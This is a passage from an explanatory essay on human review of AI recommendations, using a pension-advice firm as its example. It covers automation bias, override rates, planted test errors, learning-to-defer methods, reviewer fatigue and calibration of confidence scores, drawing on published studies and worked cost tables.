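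Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though both opinions came partly from the same X-ray. An adviser would make the second mistake by finding no guarantee in the AI's summary of a policy, then feeling reassured because the AI's draft doesn't mention one either. If the AI misread the policy, both omissions could come from that one error.

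Double-counting is worse than giving the AI too little weight, which would only have wasted some of its help, because it can leave a person less accurate than they would have been without the AI. In the researchers' calculations, the best plan gave most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. This is evidence against showing every draft to every adviser. However, the radiologists had only written instructions, a video and 50 example patients to learn how this AI behaved, and people who use a system for years may learn to weigh it better.

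Other experiments have also found that people follow a machine's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made the racial disparity in those decisions wider.

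These results are compatible with the finding that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, because someone who gives a good AI half the weight it deserves will still shift towards it when it is wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people under-weight AI advice, and its re-analysis of the radiologists' data suggested the same. The German savings bank's advisers may also have under-weighted their AI's advice when they overruled it. A firm that trains its staff only to distrust the AI could therefore make their decisions worse.

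### Rules that make bad systems look safe

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and that relying on it legitimises algorithms governments should not be using. An agency might refuse to let a dubious risk score settle benefit claims by itself, but buy the same software if a caseworker has to approve each result. If the caseworker seldom spots errors, the approval rule makes the software easier to adopt without making it safer, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the caseworker for mistakes.

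Overseers miss mistakes partly because they are short of time. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that they have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. A pension firm has no electorate, but it could gather that kind of evidence by testing whether its advisers notice missing guarantees before it relies on them to do so.

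*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the overseer can take the blame after an accident because they were the nearest person to it, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and managed it. Elish named this after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the newspapers left out the designers of the control room and the managers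 who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

An adviser with four minutes for each case is in a similar position, especially if the software shows only the AI's summary.

### What defenders of oversight reply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to research in which operators did catch automated systems' errors. They would look for what set those operators apart among four things they say an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The hurried pension adviser may have the power and the intention but lacks the knowledge, because the guarantee is in a document they have no time to open. An adviser lacks control over their own actions if the drafts they review are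 so dull and uniform that nobody could stay alert.

This also partly answers Elish. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions make someone morally responsible, so it is unfair to blame a reviewer who lacks them. If they are right, a moral crumple zone would be a sign that the firm designed the reviewer's job badly, and redesigning the job would fix it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) concede that oversight fails easily, that overseers can add errors of their own, and that a poor design creates an illusion of control. They propose treating oversight as work that needs assigned staff, training and funding, and spreading it over several layers. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, while developers look for patterns across thousands of cases and compliance staff check that the firm follows the rules. If the AI misses a guarantee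 and the adviser doesn't notice, a developer could still catch the problem by seeing that the AI has never found a guarantee in that insurer's policies.

They also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which differs from average accuracy. Suppose an adviser wrongly rejects ten sound drafts, costing each customer £500, and catches one that would have cost a customer £30,000. The adviser's decisions include nine more errors than the AI's would have, but customers are £25,000 better off overall. Most of the pooled experiments could not detect this kind of benefit if they counted every error equally.

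These replies show that oversight can work under good conditions, and Green can accept that. The disagreement is about what to assume when nobody has tested whether reviewers catch mistakes. A rule that merely requires a human reviewer is based on the assumption that they do, which the experiments give little reason to believe. A firm that wants credit for its reviewers should be able to say what share of bad drafts they stop.

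### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The figure that firms can collect most easily is the override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers reject. It mixes three things: how often the AI is wrong, how many of the wrong drafts the reviewer rejects, and how many of the sound ones. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects and *f* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects, then:

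override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different reviewers can produce the same figure. Each reviewer in the table rejects 20 of 1,000 drafts. As before, rejecting a wrong draft corrects it, and rejecting a correct one introduces an error.

| Wrong drafts from the AI | Wrong drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Override rate | Bad recommendations sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
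| 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% | 116 |

The first reviewer is perfect. The third does worse than the AI would have done alone, which could happen if a reviewer rejected every fiftieth draft without reading it.

Override rates in practice are hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags suspected clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. The drop could mean that they had learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or that they had stopped checking so carefully. Death rates stayed roughly the same, but they wouldn't show whether more patients were taking blood thinners they didn't need.

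The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts to inspect them. Radiologists who inspected about 8% of alerts agreed with the AI 81% of the time, as did those who inspected about 45%. Those in between agreed 91% of the time. The radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts seem to have bypassed the AI, and those who inspected the most seem to have examined it closely, so a manager who saw only the override rates could not have told these two groups apart.

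Later evidence about a patient may still not show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not found one, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Fewer than 4% of patients had a follow-up scan.

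Override rates are still useful for deciding where to investigate. If one adviser rejects half of the AI's drafts and a colleague with similar cases rejects almost none, at least one of them is probably making mistakes. To find out which, the firm needs experts to decide a random sample of each adviser's accepted and rejected cases without knowing what the adviser did.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

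A firm can measure *c* directly by planting drafts that it knows are wrong. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether screeners notice them. An advice firm could take old cases known to include a guarantee, delete the guarantee from the AI's summary, and mix these drafts into an adviser's queue. If the adviser approved one, the system would stop it before it reached a customer.

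If the advisers catch 18 of 30 planted errors, the firm's best estimate is that they catch 60% of errors, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%. At £60 a review, checking 100 planted drafts costs £6,000, which is much less than the loss of a single valuable guarantee. The firm should also plant drafts it knows are sound, because otherwise an adviser could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

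The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. Advisers who catch every misspelt name may still miss a guarantee that the AI left out of a fluent summary. Advisers may also read more carefully if they know that some drafts are tests. The firm could measure this benefit only by comparing teams with and without planted errors, using a separate check of their ordinary cases.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

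Another remedy is to have advisers record their own answer before they see the AI's. The AI's draft then can't shape their first view of the case, and the firm can measure how well they do unaided. But this loses much of the time that AI drafting saves, and on the earlier figures it could triple the adviser cost per case.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still use the AI badly. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then reassessed them with it. Agarwal and colleagues combined these results with those of 33 radiologists who saw each patient both with and without the AI in separate sessions. In the combined results, the AI's predictions made the radiologists worse on cases where they had confidently ruled out a disease. The researchers were studying how people change their minds, not whether judging first helps,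 so it might still be better than seeing the AI's answer straight away.

A firm could instead show the AI's recommendation only when it is likely to help. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained a system to estimate how much the information would reduce a person's chance of error in each case. The system shows the information only when the expected benefit is large enough. To train it, they needed decisions on the same cases from people who had seen the information and people who hadn't.

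On benchmark data, this selective approach worked better than either always or never showing the information. Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with participants, comparing the system's choices with letting people decide when to see an AI's prediction. The system did better or about as well, depending on the task. The results may have varied because people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

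The radiology results suggest a simple version, in which the firm hides the AI's draft when the AI's confidence is in the middle range. Advisers would soon work out what a missing draft meant, though, and might treat the case as difficult even if it looked straightforward. That could be useful, but the firm would need to test whether it is.

Adding an explanation to each recommendation is easier than either remedy, but the 2024 review found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence levels made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but that doesn't show that people rejected more of the AI's errors. A fluent explanation of why to merge could make the missing guarantee harder to notice. A link to the page of the original policy would probably help the adviser more.

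### Reviewing AI output at scale

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a debate on 9 February 2026 about whether a human in the loop is enough as systems become more complex. The consortium is a forum where the Bank and the FCA hear from banks, technology companies and academics. Some members expected human review to come under strain as firms adopt AI agents and move them from back-office work to dealing with markets.

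One member said that the number and types of errors may become hard to detect, so firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, not just its outputs. In the pension case, software could check that the AI had read every page of the old policy before drafting anything, because an adviser who sees only the finished letter cannot tell that a page was missed.

Mistakes become harder to catch as the AI improves, though each one matters just as much to the customer who receives it. An adviser who reviews 150 drafts a month will see about three bad ones if the AI is right 98% of the time. If it is right 99.8% of the time, the adviser will see fewer than four a year and must stay alert through about 1,800 drafts to catch them.

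According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* (2025), members had already raised a related worry in October 2025 that people rely too heavily on language models to summarise documents, with no human accountable for the result.

The minutes record the views of individual members, not Bank or FCA policy, but some officials seem to have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. According to the Bank of England, however, at the Consortium's June meeting one of its working groups still listed a human in the loop among its controls for generative AI, alongside auditable records and adversarial testing, in which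 testers try to make a system fail. A pension firm could do such testing by giving the AI old policies with guarantees in the small print and fixing what it misses before an adviser sees a draft.

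## Whether the human does better on the cases referred

Advisers who are good at their job may still not do well on the drafts to which the AI gives low confidence scores. A draft may score 70% because the page with the guarantee scanned badly, which an adviser who has the original policy can easily resolve. But it may also score 70% because the policy's wording is ambiguous, and then the adviser may be no more than 70% sure that the draft is right.

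Referred cases can be hard for humans too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, where the task is to say whether there is an animal in the shot. Individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of one set correctly, and an AI 97.2%. The researchers had the AI refer about 1% of images, those on which it was less reliable than people, and showed 80 referred images to 198 people online. Without the AI's help, these participants got 58.4% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

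Part of the drop comes from the design, because the participants weren't the original volunteers and the researchers chose images so that the AI was right on exactly half. But people also tended to make mistakes on the same images as the AI. When they couldn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of the images it had misclassified. Physicians reading X-rays showed the same pattern in the experiment described earlier.

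### Comparing the AI and the adviser on each case

The earlier version of Chow's rule assumed that an adviser was equally accurate on every case. To drop that assumption, let *p* be the probability that the AI is right about one particular case and *h* the probability that the adviser is right about the same case. As before, an error costs *L* and a review costs *r*, so referral is cheaper when:

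(1 − *p*) × *L* > *r* + (1 − *h*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *h* − *r*/*L*

So the firm should refer a case only when the adviser's probability of being right exceeds the AI's by more than *r*/*L*, the review cost divided by the error cost. With a £60 review and a £2,000 error, *r*/*L* is 0.03, so the adviser's probability has to be more than three percentage points higher than the AI's on that case.

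### The same month with weaker advisers

In the earlier example, the firm referred 150 of its 1,000 drafts and expected its advisers to get 95% of them right. Suppose they get only 80% right, because these drafts cover the difficult pensions. Each referral would then cost £460, made up of £60 for the review and £400 for the adviser's expected errors.

| Arrangement | Cases an adviser decides | Expected wrong recommendations | Total cost |
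|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 64.5 | £129,000 |
| Referral below 0.92 | 150 | 59.5 | £128,000 |
| Referral below 0.77 | 50 | 54.5 | £112,000 |

If the firm keeps its threshold of 0.92, it will save almost none of the £46,000 it expected. The corrected threshold is 0.80 − 0.03, or 0.77, which leaves the 100 drafts at 0.85 with the AI. Each of those drafts costs an average of £300 in errors if the AI handles it, compared with £460 if the firm refers it, so lowering the threshold saves £16,000.

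The advisers' accuracy can also vary widely around an average of 80%. Suppose they are right on 90% of the drafts at 0.85 but only 60% of the drafts at 0.60. The average is still 80%, but the best policy is now to refer the drafts at 0.85 and let the AI decide those at 0.60, where its confidence is lowest, at a total cost of £125,000. No single threshold on the AI's confidence can produce that policy. A firm that relied on the average and set its threshold at 0.77 would refer the drafts at 0.60 instead and spend £132,000, more than under full automation.

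When the adviser and the AI are both right only 60% of the time, neither should be deciding. A pensions specialist who charges £300 and is right 95% of the time would cost £400 a case including errors, half the cost of leaving the decision to the AI. Asking the insurer to confirm the terms may be even cheaper.

### How learning to defer works

To apply the rule, a firm needs an estimate of *h* for cases nobody has reviewed yet. Learning to defer gets one from past human decisions. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the method as an extension of older work on rejection, in which the system paid the same fixed penalty for every case it passed on. They replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's own decision. If *s* is 1 when the system refers a case and 0 when it decides, the loss in training is:

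(1 − *s*) × AI's loss + *s* × person's loss

If the person's expected loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the older method, ordinary rejection. Madras and colleagues give the example of an AI that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Ordinary rejection would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the AI should decide despite its low confidence. The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a reviewer is biased against some group of applicants, a less biased system should refer fewer of that group's cases.

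Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly artificial data with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. The method made the combined system more accurate or fairer, but simulated people can't show how real reviewers would respond.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the method a sounder theoretical basis. They treat "refer" as one more answer the system can give, so a pension system would choose between "merge", "keep" and "refer". For each past case, training raises the system's score for the correct answer, and also raises its score for "refer" if the adviser got that case right.

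With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores reproduce the case-by-case rule. Suppose "merge" is right with probability 0.6 and "keep" with probability 0.4, and advisers are right on 80% of such cases. Each score approaches its probability divided by the sum of all three, 1.8, so "merge" gets 0.33, "keep" gets 0.22 and "refer" gets 0.44. The system refers the case because 0.8 is more than 0.6. Mozannar and Sontag show how to add a penalty for the reviewer's time, and they prove that minimising their training loss leads to the best rule. The loss that Madras and colleagues used lacks that guarantee.

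### Training the two parts together or separately

Mozannar and Sontag train the AI and its referral rule together, so that the AI can specialise in the cases it will keep. This helps most when the model is simple or data are scarce. In one of their examples, the expert makes no mistakes on the larger of two groups. A simple model trained on both groups does badly on each, but it could do very well on the smaller group if its training left out the cases that the expert will handle.

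Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training because it makes a system fragile. If the pension AI has learned to ignore old policies and the adviser who handles them falls ill, the AI has to decide the cases it is worst at. They therefore train the AI on all cases and build a separate model to predict when people will be right. A separate model would also suit an advice firm that buys its AI from a supplier and can't retrain it.

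### Why the firm needs records of human decisions

Both approaches require records that many firms don't keep. For each past case, the firm needs the facts the AI would see, the answer a person gave and the correct answer. The correct answer must come from a source other than the person being assessed. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chest X-ray for which the correct answer is a diagnosis that three or more radiologists agree on, and the human decision comes from a different radiologist.

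Old recommendation letters are therefore not enough, because they record what advisers recommended but not whether the advice was right. If the advisers had already seen an AI's draft, the letters are also weak evidence of how well they would do without one. A firm that has only asked advisers about doubtful cases will not know how accurate they are on easy ones.

A firm can still answer the main question with a modest number of records. If advisers get 80 of 100 past referrals right, their true accuracy on such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. The right threshold then lies between 0.68 and 0.84. At any threshold in that range, the firm in the example would refer the drafts at 0.60 and automate those at 0.85. The 100 reviews would cost £6,000, plus the fees of the panel that decides the correct answers. Separate estimates for each insurer or type of policy would need many more reviews.

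Some of what makes an adviser useful will never appear in the records. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a referral system must identify the cases where each party does better, and that it can't fully do this when the person uses information the system lacks. For example, the records can show that phone calls generally improve advice for 58-year-old customers, but not which of those customers will mention an illness. Nalisnick and colleagues add that a system able to predict everyone's answers perfectly could make the decisions itself.

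### Finding the best rule is computationally hard

Even with good records, training may not find the best combination of AI and referral rule. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest setup, in which the AI and the referral rule each add up weighted facts about a case and compare the total with a cut-off. They assumed that some pair of such rules, working with the human, would make no mistakes. Even then, no efficient method can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different (NP and RP) are the same. Without a human in the system, a perfect rule of this kind is easy to find whenever one exists.

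It is hard to decide what the AI should learn and which cases it should keep, because each decision depends on the other.

The result concerns the worst possible data, so learning to defer may still work in practice. For moderately sized problems, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method that commercial software can run, and it can include a cap on the referral rate or a requirement for equal error rates across groups. For larger problems, they give an approximate method that performed well in their tests. But earlier methods all failed on an artificial problem that had a perfect solution, so a firm shouldn't assume that its supplier's training procedure has found the best division. It should compare the procedure's division with that of a plain confidence threshold on held-out cases, since the threshold takes almost no work to set up.

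### Several reviewers with limited time

A firm with several advisers also has to decide who gets each referral. If one adviser is best at everything, the case-by-case rule would send that person every case, which is more than one person can handle.

Suppose 50 old policies and 50 new ones need review, and two advisers can take 50 each. Amira is right on 95% of old policies and 96% of new ones, and Ben on 70% of old ones and 94% of new ones. Amira is slightly better at new policies, but the pair will make 17 errors if she takes those and five or six if she takes the old ones. The firm has to plan the whole batch together, because giving a case to the adviser who is best at it uses up time that another case may need more.

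Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system that does this. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to decide a case correctly. A planning program then assigns the whole batch of cases without exceeding any analyst's capacity. The system can learn from records in which only one analyst decided each case, whereas earlier methods for teams generally needed every analyst's opinion on every case.

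It also gives more weight in training to cases where a mistake would be more serious. In the main test, missing a fraud was treated as about 17 times as bad as rejecting an honest applicant.

The researchers used a public set of one million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An initial AI raised alerts, and the system divided them among a second AI and nine simulated analysts, whose mistakes depended on the details of each case. The total cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average. In the main test with fewer alerts, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 units when the AI decided them all, 4.0 when the alerts went out at random and 3.4 with planned assignment. (A missed fraud counts as one unit.)

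Planning clearly beat random assignment in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, false alarms were penalized least, there were few alerts, and the system's estimates of who would be right were no better than chance. An advice firm with three advisers and sparse records could easily be in the same position, and might do as well with a simple rule, such as sending old policies to whoever knows them best.

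### When the referred cases all look alike

All of these methods assume that referral doesn't change a person's accuracy. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. An AI tends to be least sure about the kinds of case it rarely saw in training, so it refers a large share of them. In a chest X-ray dataset, the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. When three common methods referred about 10% of all cases, they referred 38–48% of that class.

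The researchers then tested how such a stream affects people by having 226 online participants each classify 150 galaxies, all referred by an AI, as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw an even mix, and others saw a stream in which 90% of the galaxies were of one kind. Participants correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the mix was even, and 62% when nearly every galaxy was smooth. Accuracy on the other kind also fell as it became more common.

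This is the opposite of what happens to airport screeners, who tend to miss weapons because weapons are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants grew uneasy about giving the same answer so often. Participants with skewed streams were more likely to be wrong when they switched after a long run of one answer. An adviser who has written "keep the guarantee" 20 times in a row might also start to doubt that answer in the next case.

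The participants weren't experts, got no feedback and didn't know what mix to expect, so professionals may be less affected. The study found no significant effect of the mix on overall accuracy, only on which kind of galaxy people got wrong. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases they receive may be uneven, which would be easy to try, but they didn't test it.

### Tired reviewers

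Reviewers may also get worse as the day goes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for a person's likely tiredness by counting the cases they have already decided. The researchers tested it on four image datasets with simulated experts, who improved briefly as they warmed up and then declined. Averaged over different referral rates, the system was about one to three percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method.

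One test used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If an adviser's accuracy fell by the same 12 points, from 95% to 83%, the firm's threshold would drop from 0.92 to 0.80 during the day. In the morning, an adviser should then review a draft scored at 0.85, but by late afternoon the AI should decide it. For a pension transfer, it is better to leave the draft until the next morning.

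In these simulations, how often the experts made mistakes depended on how tired they were, not on how difficult the image was. This leaves out the main reason to worry about referred cases, which is that experts may make more mistakes on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that every case is equally tiring, although an ambiguous 1970s policy probably tires an adviser more than a clear modern one. The results support keeping track of workload, but they don't show how many hard cases an adviser can handle in a day.

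### Learning from referrals while a queue builds up

The earlier models of congestion showed that the threshold should be lower when queues are long. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence is also unknown at the start. The system can estimate it only from cases that people have finished reviewing, and those reviews arrive late when the queue is long.

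Such a system can overestimate the AI's accuracy after a few early successes. If the AI is right only 60% of the time at some confidence level, its first three reviewed answers will still all be right about one time in five. A system that treats this record as the AI's true accuracy may stop referring such cases, and then no human reviews will reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far. Their system therefore refers more cases at first and fewer as good results accumulate, while still allowing for the length of the queue.

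They tested it on maths and medical questions that two small language models had answered, with 100 runs of 100,000 questions for each combination. Extra cost was measured against a system that knew the AI's accuracy from the start, and a refined version of the cautious method had the lowest in all six combinations. The experts were simulated and always right. Advisers who are wrong on 20% of referred drafts would also give the system wrong information about the AI, so an advice firm would need a panel to check some of their answers.

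### What to show with a referred case

Changing what the reviewer sees may be the simplest way to improve decisions on referred cases. In the wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues showed every participant some images alone, some with a note that the AI had referred them, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both the note and the prediction. The note by itself worked best and raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers think people concentrated harder once they knew an image was difficult.

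Seeing the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy on average. Compared with seeing the image alone, it raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. People already gave most of the AI's correct answers on their own, so seeing those answers could improve accuracy only in the remaining cases.

That average depends on the AI being right on exactly half of the images. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, showing the prediction would start to help once the AI was right on more than about 63% of the referred cases. In the pension example, an adviser might do slightly better without the AI's recommendation on a draft scored at 0.60, but better with it on one scored at 0.85. This is only a rough guide, since the researchers doubt that their results would hold for other tasks or for experts. Two wildlife specialists who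 took the same test benefited from the note, but otherwise responded a little differently.

A note saying that the AI abstained can also mislead the human. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld its doubtful predictions. Withholding them partly offset the harm that wrong predictions did to treatment decisions. But when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they made significantly more false negative errors, in which they missed something that was there, possibly because they took the abstention to mean that the AI had found nothing.

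An adviser who sees a blank space where the recommendation should be could make the same mistake and conclude that the policy contains no guarantee. A more specific note, such as "The AI could not read page 14", might prevent this by showing the adviser where to look without suggesting an answer. The firm could test the wording by planting old cases with known guarantees among the referrals and comparing how many guarantees advisers find with each version.

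### Keeping skills when the easy cases have gone

Sending advisers only hard cases could gradually weaken the skill that makes them worth consulting. Trainees learn from simple transfers what a normal pension looks like, and experienced advisers rely on that knowledge to notice when something is odd. The firm will also need advisers who can handle ordinary cases quickly if the AI breaks down and every request goes to a person.

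These studies can't show how serious the loss would be, because they used either short sessions with real people or simulations. There is some evidence that the work isn't demoralising. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases an AI had referred than on a random selection, though this doesn't show that they would stay skilled.

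Alves and colleagues raise a related problem of fairness. If the system gives the best analyst the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who compares error rates may mistake the best analyst for the worst. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, both to compare analysts fairly and to update the system as their performance changes.

The same practice could help advisers keep their skills. If the firm in the example sent advisers 20 of its drafts at 0.98 each month, and the advisers decided those cases afresh with 95% accuracy, the firm would pay £120 more per case than with automation, or £2,400 a month, half of it for extra mistakes. Practising on 20 closed cases would cost only £1,200 in staff time and put no customer at risk, and the advisers could see the correct answers straight afterwards.

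## Whether the AI's confidence marks out the cases it gets wrong

Even good advisers can't correct a bad draft they never see. The AI's confidence score therefore has to be calibrated, so that it matches the AI's accuracy. It also has to rank drafts well, with wrong ones scoring lower than right ones.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose the AI writes 100 drafts and 80 are right. If it scores every draft at 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't show which 20 are wrong. If it scores the right drafts at 0.99 and the wrong ones at 0.95, its ranking is perfect, but it is badly overconfident, with an average score of 0.98. The table uses the earlier costs of £2,000 for an error and £160 for a referral.

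| Scores | Result at a threshold of 0.92 | Cost | Result at the best threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every draft | All 100 go to advisers | £16,000 | All 100 go to advisers | £16,000 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | All 100 go to customers | £40,000 | The 20 wrong drafts go to advisers | £3,200 |

Poor calibration puts the threshold in the wrong place, which the firm can fix by testing other thresholds on past cases. But if the confidence score ranks drafts poorly, no threshold will separate good drafts from bad ones, and the firm needs a better score.

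Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first set of scores in the table has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the second has an AUROC of 1.

Recalibrating an AI's confidence scores often does not improve how they rank cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, showed that if a correction keeps cases in the same order, a firm that always refers the same share of cases will refer the same ones as before. In their tests on image classification, the most widely used correction made scores much better calibrated but hardly improved the choice of cases to refer. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved that choice most.

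### What poor calibration costs

In the earlier example, a firm with 1,000 requests a month automated the 250 drafts scored at 0.93. Suppose the AI is right on only 80% of them.

| Drafts | Cost the firm expects | Actual cost | Cost after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at 0.98, automated | £24,000 | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| 250 at 0.93 | £35,000 (automated) | £100,000 (automated) | £40,000 (referred) |
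| 150 at 0.85 or 0.60, referred | £24,000 | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| Total | £83,000 | £148,000 | £88,000 |

With the bad scores, referral costs only £12,000 less than having an adviser decide every case. Recalibration lowers the score of the 250 drafts to 0.80, below the threshold of 0.92, so advisers review them too. That saves £60,000 a month, but the firm needs enough advisers for 400 reviews instead of 150.

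The scores in this example also rank some drafts wrongly, since drafts scored 0.93 are right less often than those scored 0.85. This does no harm while the firm can refer both groups, but it matters if the firm has one adviser with time for only 100 reviews. If the firm refers the drafts with the lowest original scores first, the adviser will review the 50 drafts at 0.60 and then 50 at 0.85, and each review in the second group saves £140. Reviewing 50 of the drafts at 0.93 instead would save £240 each, or £5,000 more in total.

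### Where the scores come from

A conventional classifier, such as one that reads chest X-rays, calculates a number for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The highest probability is its confidence score.

A language model has no single confidence score. It writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each. If the answer is one word, such as "merge" or "keep", the probability of that word can be the score. This works less well for a whole letter, because the model may be unsure only about the wording. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a variant that shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the score.

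A firm can also ask the model to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, or ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Both methods work even when the firm can use the model only through a supplier's service. The firm can also train a separate checking model on past cases to predict whether the main model's answer is right. The checking model may use the main model's internal activity, which suppliers often don't reveal.

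### How well the scores work in recent models

On easy questions, asking a model how confident it is can separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to models from two families. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different questions could have changed these figures considerably.

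In professional subjects, a model's confidence is a weaker guide to which of its answers are wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-sized models that reason at length before they answer. The table gives the average AUROC across the three.

| Subject | Stated confidence, one answer | Agreement among eight answers | Both combined, two answers | Both combined, eight answers |
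|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Economics | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Business | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Combining the two signals helped in every subject. But in law, which is probably the subject closest to reading the small print of a pension policy, even the best score ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Larger models may do better.

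An older and smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, did poorly on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "true" were each too unreliable to use alone in deciding when the model should abstain. The model got nearly every competition maths problem wrong. It gave usable confidence ratings for only three of the 50 problems, and those ratings averaged 92%.

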